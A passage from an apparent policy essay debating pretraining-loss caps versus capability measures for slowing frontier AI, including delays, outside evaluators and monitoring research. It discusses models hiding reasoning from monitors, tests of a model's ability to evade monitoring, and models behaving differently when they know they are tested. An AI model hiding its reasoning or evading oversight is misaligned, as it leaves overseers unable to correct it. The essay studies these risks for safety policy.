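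Supporters of a cap have the opposite worry, that better base models will hide more of their reasoning. Kaplan concedes there are signs of this. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. He replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining.

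A stronger monitor may decipher garbled reasoning or detect suspicious actions, but it can't read reasoning that the other model never wrote down. Kaplan concludes that capping only pretraining is the greater risk. His argument is plausible, especially given the recent incidents, but nobody has measured which risk is greater. Both sides agree that a cap on pretraining with no rule for reinforcement learning would be a bad idea.

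### Kaplan's counterproposal

Four days before Kaplan's post, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had never named a specific measure. Kaplan now names several. He would keep loss as an early warning and track three more things:

- the overall ability of the model after all its training, using an index such as ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring, using tests built for that purpose
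- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved

Some data exist for the third. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, and gives a first snapshot of each. These figures bear more directly on the danger of recursive self-improvement than loss or benchmark scores do.

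Kaplan also relies on outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The evaluators could test unreleased models, which would be the first to speed up research. He adds a delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would wait a number of days before using it to develop more capable AI, so that evaluators have time to examine it.

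This fits the broader plan in Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, published on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement among Amodei's principles for legislation. Amodei also announced in his essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft.

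Kaplan's measures would detect the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but they have weaknesses that loss does not. Capability tests run out of hard questions, and they require a trained model, so the results arrive after the riskier stage is over. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring are reliable only to the extent that the model doesn't know it is being tested. There is a stronger case for basing a limit on both ECI and loss than on either alone. ECI rose at its usual pace in 2026, so it would have given no sign that OpenAI's pretraining had changed, and loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in the two years before.

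### What a sudden change of pace does to a limit

Suppose developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.80 in December 2025, when GPT-5.2's loss was 0.888. Based on the trend up to then, the limit would have seemed about four years away, a reasonable period for developing a new way to monitor AI. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with a loss of 0.783, nine months later.

The limit would still have applied at the right loss, which is an advantage over a rule tied to a date. But monitoring research would have had nine months instead of four years, and there is no reason to think it would have sped up by the same factor. The companies would have had to stop for perhaps three years, far longer than they expected when they agreed. A limit that seems minor at signing can become very burdensome, and the pressure to drop it would be greatest when progress is fastest.

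Outsiders also learned of the change about nine months late. Under an agreement, companies would have to report the loss of each new base model, including those they don't release, soon after training it.

If pretraining loss went back to falling at its earlier, slower rate, a limit of 0.70 would not affect OpenAI's released models for almost three years. Reinforcement learning could keep making the models more capable during that time, and people might mistakenly assume they were safe because their loss was still well above the limit.

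Progress can also build up under a limit and take effect once the limit is lifted. Lorica repeats a concern from Kaplan's post that companies would use the wait to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman makes the same objection to any rule that restricts finished models but not research, because the methods would keep improving and the slowdown would probably end abruptly if a rival stole them. If gw's catch-up explanation is right, OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026 because of progress that had built up earlier, and lifting a limit after two years could have much the same effect.

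For this reason, Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, which also slows the experiments behind new methods, or require a delay before companies use new models. Such a delay, similar to the one in Kaplan's counterproposal, wouldn't require anyone to choose the right loss in advance. But in six weeks, the loss falls by about 0.018 at METR's fast slope and 0.0025 at the slow one, so a fixed delay holds back more progress when progress is fast but gives evaluators no extra time to examine it.

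The same difficulty would recur at each limit in the series Pachocki hopes for. If the limits were 0.05 apart, companies would reach a new one every four months at the fast slope and about every two years at the slow one. At the fast slope, unless monitoring research produced a milestone every four months, companies would spend much of their time waiting for the next one.
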